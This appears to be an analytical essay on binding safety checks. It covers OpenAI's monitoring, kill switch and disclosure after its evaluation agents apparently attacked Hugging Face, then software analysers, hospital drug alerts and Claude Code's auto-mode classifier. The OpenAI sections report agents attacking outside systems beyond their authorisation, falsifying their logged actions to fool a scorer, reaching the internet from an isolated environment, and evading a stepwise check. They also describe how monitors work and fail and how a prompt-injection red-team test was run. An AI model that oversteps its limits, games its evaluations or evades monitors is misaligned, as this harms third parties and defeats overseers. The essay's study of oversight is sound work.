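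The "current" monitor is the one OpenAI was using in late August, after it had studied the incident. To review old transcripts, the company had improved its monitoring techniques specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitor shares those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing it on a case it already knew. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms, and a monitor that raised them many times every night would have alerted the security team that night too.

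Paging someone does not by itself stop a run. The responders on 27 June had an alert and a largely correct explanation for it, but still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI's claim shows that people would have known earlier, but their response would have depended on the rules they were following.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards it uses in its products. One is "auto-review" in Codex, its coding agent, in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI says that its product classifiers would also have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. The classifier result is less impressive because the task in ExploitGym is to write attacks, so a classifier that flags attacks would presumably also have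 flagged an agent that was doing exactly what OpenAI had asked.

Auto-review is more promising because it assesses individual actions, although OpenAI doesn't report how many permitted actions it would have flagged. It blocks risky actions or prompts the user to confirm them. An evaluation with thousands of agents doesn't have a user available for each one, so before turning on auto-review, OpenAI would have to decide what happens when nobody responds to a confirmation request.

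### Nearly complete coverage of one kind of work

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. After a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, reviewed everything the agent had seen and done, along with its reasoning. The system sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported on their own, and others that they hadn't.

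The monitor missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. If the agents ran 100,000 sessions in a month, it would miss fewer than 100. Those sessions would come mainly from people who had built their own tools, so they wouldn't be a random sample. Still, few safety checks have such high coverage.

But the 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, which didn't include ExploitGym runs. Four months later, the monitor didn't cover any of the work of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A coverage figure offers no reassurance about activities it doesn't count, and the people who decide what to count may leave out whatever they consider harmless. In August, OpenAI described its earlier coverage of coding agents as "a significant majority", which is vaguer than 99.9% and may be based on a different definition.

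The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations. This implies that the companies' safeguards did not cover everything.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal work in which a model uses tools, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of a document that OpenAI published in November. As a rule, employees who use Codex must also keep auto-review on. Unlike the after-session monitor, auto-review can stop an action.

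### When an unanswered alert stops the work

OpenAI's new monitoring has several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning as a whole. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

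For the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run, but under the new rule they would have to show that the alert was false to let it continue. Knowing which evaluation had triggered the alert wouldn't be enough.

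In August the rule still depended on somebody answering the page. OpenAI was building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered, but at that point the evaluation would keep running.

This monitoring uses a lot of computing power, though researchers notice it only when it raises an alert. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the model it monitors. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, but 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work by the model is about a sixth of the total. A manager who is short of computing power will see that sixth every day and will rarely see what the monitoring prevents. The drift theory would predict pressure to reduce the monitoring, though nobody has reported any so far.

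At first, OpenAI required the new monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, used tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, a more capable model it was preparing to release, the requirement covered all work with tools. A capability threshold works only if the company judges a new model's capability correctly, and according to Pachocki, it had recently failed to do that. OpenAI now says it monitors all tool use, which avoids the problem.

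OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop its models. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitor sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The stop therefore works even if a researcher forgets to program it into an experiment.

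Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. In November this applied to all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI has accepted that a fault in one central system can halt its most valuable experiments, whereas Cisco and the makers of several other tools chose not to let a fault in their tools stop work on a single developer's laptop.

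The delay of up to 35 seconds exists because the software briefly caches a job's permission. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this shortcut. It presumably saves a lookup on every request, but it also lets a dangerous job run for another half-minute. OpenAI says it is working to remove the delay.

On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's timings, relayed by 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Most of that time may have gone to deciding whether to stop the job, in which case cutting the shutdown itself to 35 seconds would help little. It is unclear from the summary whether the 30-minute rule covered an alert of this severity. If it did,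 staff took far longer than the rule allowed.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. Its November document describes a stricter system that automatically pages the security team and stops the job when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes a slow human decision for one kind of event that is easy to define. Automatic stops would be harder to use for "deception" or "sabotage", because a monitor has to interpret what an agent is trying to do and will be wrong more often.

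### When the evidence gets worse

Much of this monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The agents in July did so freely, and some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Later models may write down less. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the newer model, quotes Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", where CoT stands for chain of thought. It reports that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. A monitor that covers every session and never crashes could therefore still miss more each year.

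Developers can also make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence by rewarding reasoning that looks good during training. The model may then learn to write reassuring reasoning whatever it is doing, and a monitor that reads it will find nothing wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try not to grade reasoning text in training, but both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally graded some of it. Evidently, neither had a verifier that would block a training job that broke this rule.

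Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July had also falsified some of their own recorded actions, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two reports may describe different records. If so, the incident is a reason to keep the log a monitor reads somewhere the agent can't write to.

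Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes a complaint from Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, that AI analysis of the incident was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Fortune infers that using AI models to monitor other models' reasoning may not be very effective. This is a fair warning, but explaining what hundreds of agents did over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is discussing stolen passwords. A model that is unreliable at the first task can still be useful for the second if people check what it flags.

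A monitor that looks at one action at a time can reach the wrong conclusion even when its evidence is honest and complete. OpenAI describes a model built to work for long periods that got round an internal check through steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused its internal use of the model and rebuilt the monitoring to consider the whole sequence of actions. Hossain's volunteers faced the same difficulty.

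### Work that OpenAI did stop

Checks at AI laboratories do not always give way to schedules. In the months after the attack, OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

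Astra's abilities were a separate reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block even internal use. Before the incident, OpenAI had let research models run with fewer safeguards than its products. It now requires some evidence of good behaviour before its staff can use a model.

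In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter commentary, calls the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

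These decisions are good evidence against the strongest version of the drift theory, since few checks are more intrusive than one that delays a flagship product. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving its predecessor didn't delay the company for long. But a test is still binding even if it can only delay a release until the next model passes.

Google and Cloudflare loosened checks after outages that customers had noticed, while OpenAI tightened its checks after a widely reported attack. Each company was trying to avoid the kind of failure that had just embarrassed it, which suggests that publicity affects how strict a check is, perhaps as much as any calculation of harm. OpenAI's latest account came only four months after the attack, too soon to tell whether the company will keep the new rules after a year of false alarms.

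Some of OpenAI's stricter standards are also still plans. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain types of advanced training run. OpenAI called the most rigorous form of this an aspiration and said it was still working on the framework.

*Blocking monitors are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the unusual argument that OpenAI was better off without a binding check in July. It compares the attack with an alternative in which good controls contained the same agents and nobody learned what they would otherwise have done. It argues that the attack was the better outcome because it led to an outside investigation and wide public discussion. A block can hide the danger it prevents, and the seat-belt interlock and the warfarin alert had a version of this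 problem. But a monitor that blocks an action can also record it, and OpenAI could have published the record. The attack also harmed Hugging Face, when the lesson was OpenAI's to learn.

### What companies choose to disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company whose checks failed, which decided what to investigate and how to describe it. It published some unflattering details, such as the advice of 27 June, but it had less choice than usual about disclosing the incident, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If agents misbehave entirely inside a laboratory, the public will usually find out only if the laboratory discloses it. According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group decides when people disagree.

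For the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues (two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems) spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looking mainly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. No outsider has therefore checked the claim that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, or the account of what staff knew in May and June.

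OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, other than the basic terms of the work. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also say that they were anxious not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, which affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

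METR worked under similar limits when it assessed the four companies. Each company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so one that disliked the findings could have left before approving the use of its private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Such reports are therefore more likely to understate gaps in monitoring than to exaggerate them.

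OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces that METR and three other organisations will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

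## Checks redesigned to interrupt less, and what was measured afterwards

Programmers at Facebook at first ignored a safety check called Infer but later acted on most of its findings, although it looked for the same faults throughout. Infer is a static analyser that searches the company's apps for faults such as crashes and memory leaks. At first it ran once a night over the whole Android app and produced a list of findings, and staff assigned 20 to 30 of them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that almost nobody acted on these findings, although the team thought fewer than 20% were false alarms.

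Facebook then had Infer comment on each code change while other programmers were reviewing it, and programmers fixed more than 70% of what it reported. Facebook had earlier put the figure at about 80%. The programmers explained that fixing an old fault means putting aside a new task and remembering the old code. They also said the fault may have nothing to do with their work, or its author may have left the company. During a review, the author still has the code in mind and has probably just caused the fault.

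Besides arriving at a different time, the review comments covered only faults that the new change introduced, whereas the nightly list covered old code. Old faults may matter less, because testing and use have already exposed the worst ones. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) report in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that Google's programmers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the company's repository. Some of Infer's improvement may therefore come from showing people faults that mattered more.

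Infer's comments don't stop a change by themselves, but findings from Zoncolan, Facebook's security analyser, can lead to a block. Zoncolan comments directly on a change only for the kinds of fault it detects very reliably. It sends less certain findings to an on-call security engineer, who can block the change, and puts the rest on a list for specialists. In six months, Facebook fixed 211 severe problems found during review and 122 found in existing code, although only about a third of Zoncolan's categories were active during review. Facebook accepts more false alarms for security than for style, but most programmers don't see them under this arrangement.

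### Google's limit on false alarms

Showing warnings during code review doesn't always work. Google tried three times to get its programmers to use FindBugs, a Java analyser. It first put the findings in a central list, but few people visited it. Then, over a week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640. Google later added the warnings to code reviews, but abandoned this in 2011. False alarms had made programmers distrust the tool, and two people working on the same code could see different warnings because their settings differed.

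Google's later system mostly avoids ordinary compiler warnings, which programmers had ignored. Instead, each check either stops the build or comments during code review. A check may stop the build only if it never flags correct code and its findings are easy to understand and fix. Before switching on such a check, Google's tool-builders fix every existing violation in the company's code, so it stops programmers only when they introduce a new one.

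The comments come from a system called Tricorder, which allows up to 10% of an analyser's findings to be "effective false positives". Google counts any finding on which the programmer takes no positive action as an effective false positive, even if the fault is real. Reviewers can click "Please fix", and both reviewers and authors can complain by clicking "Not useful". If complaints about an analyser exceed the 10% limit, Tricorder's team switches it off until its makers improve it. In January 2018 people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day, so complaints made up about 5% of the clicks. But people who ignore a finding may click neither button, so the true share of effective false positives is probably higher.

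Complaints can also be wrong. About once a week, somebody objected to a check on a text-formatting function because they mistakenly thought the function accepted certain codes. The check's makers rewrote its message to name the accepted code, and the complaints stopped. Loosening the check instead would have let real faults through.

Sadowski and colleagues admit that they chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily. It suits faults that do modest harm, but it would rule out the hypothetical checker described earlier, whose alerts were real only 1.8% of the time. Each of those alerts was still worth investigating when missing a real fault would cost $10,000. Facebook sends doubtful security findings to specialists, which seems better for rare and serious faults.

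Some Google teams have asked for checks that block changes, usually for specialised rules that produce no false alarms. The drift theory doesn't easily explain why these programmers wanted a check to become more binding. Google's management didn't usually require anyone to use the analysers, so the teams had a choice.

### Drug alerts sorted by severity

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital displayed the alerts differently according to severity and made the most severe ones hard stops, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity. The researchers examined 71,350 alerts from a year of records.

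| | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe alerts | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians paid attention, because they couldn't dismiss a hard stop. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since clinicians at the hospital with tiered alerts accepted them almost three times as often. But the hospitals had different staff and patients, and nobody assigned the designs at random. The comparison also doesn't show how many patients avoided harm or, as in the warfarin trial, went without a drug they needed.

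Reducing the number of alerts seems to help less. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that began showing only severe drug interaction alerts. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with only one alert, the share of interaction alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

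The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but the number of interaction alerts clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175. If many of the 223 lost acceptances would have prevented harm, the redesign made patients less safe even though the rate rose. The hospital also couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier records. Clinicians may always have accepted severe alerts more often, in which case the redesign didn't make them more attentive. Throughout, the alerts appeared in identical type and only when the clinician tried to sign the orders.

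Hospitals can also end up with more interruptions. Wong, Wright and colleagues found much higher rates of alerts and overrides in a commercial prescribing system than in the older one they compared it with. They reviewed 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that should not be combined and found no resulting harm. That is reassuring, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 7%.

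Making an alert quieter has a drawback too. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of reminders about helping patients stop smoking, clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that didn't. Letting clinicians postpone the alert saved them no time, partly because the alert came back.

Most evidence on hospital alerts comes from comparisons without random assignment, which tend to give more favourable results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that prescribing improved in 50 of 56 studies that followed hospitals over time, but in only 8 of 13 randomised trials. Of the 69 studies, 58 didn't report whether patients fared better.

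### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who find constant permission prompts tiresome. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server and tries to delete those that look old.

In auto mode, Claude Code first compares each action with an allow-list. Tools that only read or search run without further review, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can usually undo. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply. But auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as "allow any Python program", until the user switches to another mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written such a rule, so suspending these rules means the most dangerous commands are checked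 again. Anthropic calls its list of overly broad rules best-effort, because no such list can be complete.

The deletion isn't on the allow-list, so it goes to a classifier, a second model that starts with a fast filter. The filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the deletion, the classifier does a slower review, reasoning in writing before it decides. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text of files and web pages. A persuasive explanation from the agent therefore can't affect the verdict, and neither can instructions an attacker has hidden on a web page. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

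Here the classifier blocks the action, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to bypass the block. The agent might delete only the local branches or ask what the user meant. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user. If it is running without a user, it stops.

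The agent can't dismiss a refusal, but the user often doesn't have to do anything about it. Most of the checks discussed so far instead interrupt the person who wants to finish the work. Users can still leave auto mode with a keystroke. The classifier should refuse one category of actions, which includes sending secrets outside the company, even when the user explicitly asks. Users who insist must switch modes or run the command themselves.

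### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

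The second look removed about 95% of false alarms but let through more than twice as many overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

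Whether the second look is worthwhile depends on who handles the false alarms. Suppose again that 100 of a million actions are harmful, and that all million reach the classifier. The second look prevents about 81,000 false alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions, which cause about $100,000 in losses at $10,000 each. If a person spends $5 worth of time on each false alarm, the second look saves $405,000, far more than those losses. If the agent simply tries another way, at ten cents each time, the second look saves only $8,100, and the fast filter alone would be better. In practice, though, an agent facing only the fast filter would reach 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again.

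Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. Few people may review that carefully, given that paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since those tests, using results from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

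Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 720 times to hijack Claude models running in auto mode through instructions hidden in content they read, and never succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helped, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks off.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the false positive rate were 0.4% and each session had 25 reviewed actions, all harmless, nearly 10% of sessions would still include at least one refusal. Gusto's reason for adopting auto mode is more informative. Permission prompts had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, as the workaround theory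 predicts.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where an agent's mistakes can do little damage. By September 2026, auto mode was the default on most plans, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed isolation as optional. The classifier had improved in the meantime, but Anthropic had also dropped a precaution that many users would have found inconvenient.

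### Harm in flagged sessions

Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic examined.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have saved manual approval for their riskiest work. The sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

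Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes appear different, because the harmful share depends on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they also flag 976 harmless sessions in auto mode but only 357 with manual approval, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, or how many there were in total. It could have settled the question by giving auto mode to a random half of new users during the rollout and counting serious harm in all sessions from both groups.

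### When the classifier can't answer

As of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code's auto mode doesn't approve an action that needs classifier review if the classifier is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer. The agent can try again after a few seconds. Meanwhile, it can still read, search and edit files in the working folder, because those actions don't need the classifier. If the conversation is too long for the classifier to read, Claude Code asks the user to approve the action, or ends the run if no user is present. If auto mode isn't available when a session starts, the session uses manual approval.

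This is close to the limited mode that NIST allows when logging fails. An outage at Anthropic stops most of the actions that could cause serious damage, but some work can continue. The user's own hook scripts still fail open unless the user has changed the "onFailure" setting.

Falling back on manual approval when the classifier is down keeps the check formally mandatory, but it relies on the same people who approve 97% of prompts. During a long outage, they would also face many more prompts than they were used to. Refusing only the riskiest actions until the classifier recovers would probably be safer.

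### Other ways to keep a check binding

A check can fall back on the last settings that worked, as Cloudflare plans for its bot detector. This is safest with a limit on how old the settings may be, because a broken update could otherwise leave the check using an outdated list of attackers. When the settings reach that limit, the system still has to fail open or closed, but engineers have had time to repair the fault.

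Some hard stops need an emergency override, like the one for the antibiotic in the warfarin trial. Clinicians used that override only seven times, so one person could have reviewed all their recorded reasons in an afternoon. Recorded reasons help only if somebody reads them, and if staff use an override hundreds of times a day, it becomes another prompt to click through.

A team can test a monitor by regularly sending it something harmless that it should block, as Liao did with the markers in his tests. Hourly tests will usually reveal a silent failure within an hour, whereas Equifax took more than a year to discover its own. The test has to follow the same path as real traffic. A signal that only confirms the program is running wouldn't have helped Equifax, whose detectors never stopped running. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested human reviewers in much the same way.

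Developers can also reserve hard stops for actions that nobody can undo. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks actions that permanently destroy files that existed before the session, mass-delete cloud storage, or overwrite shared code history. Anthropic has added to this list in several releases, for example with commands that switch off a safety guard. The check has become stricter in some respects while interrupting people less, although the longer list may raise the false alarm rate above the 0.4% Anthropic measured earlier.

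Claude Code keeps a few checks in the mode that otherwise bypasses permissions. It still asks before deleting certain critical folders, such as the user's entire home folder, and the user can't approve the deletion in advance by writing a rule. If no user is present, it refuses to delete them. People who have switched off almost every other check probably tolerate this one because they hardly ever see it.
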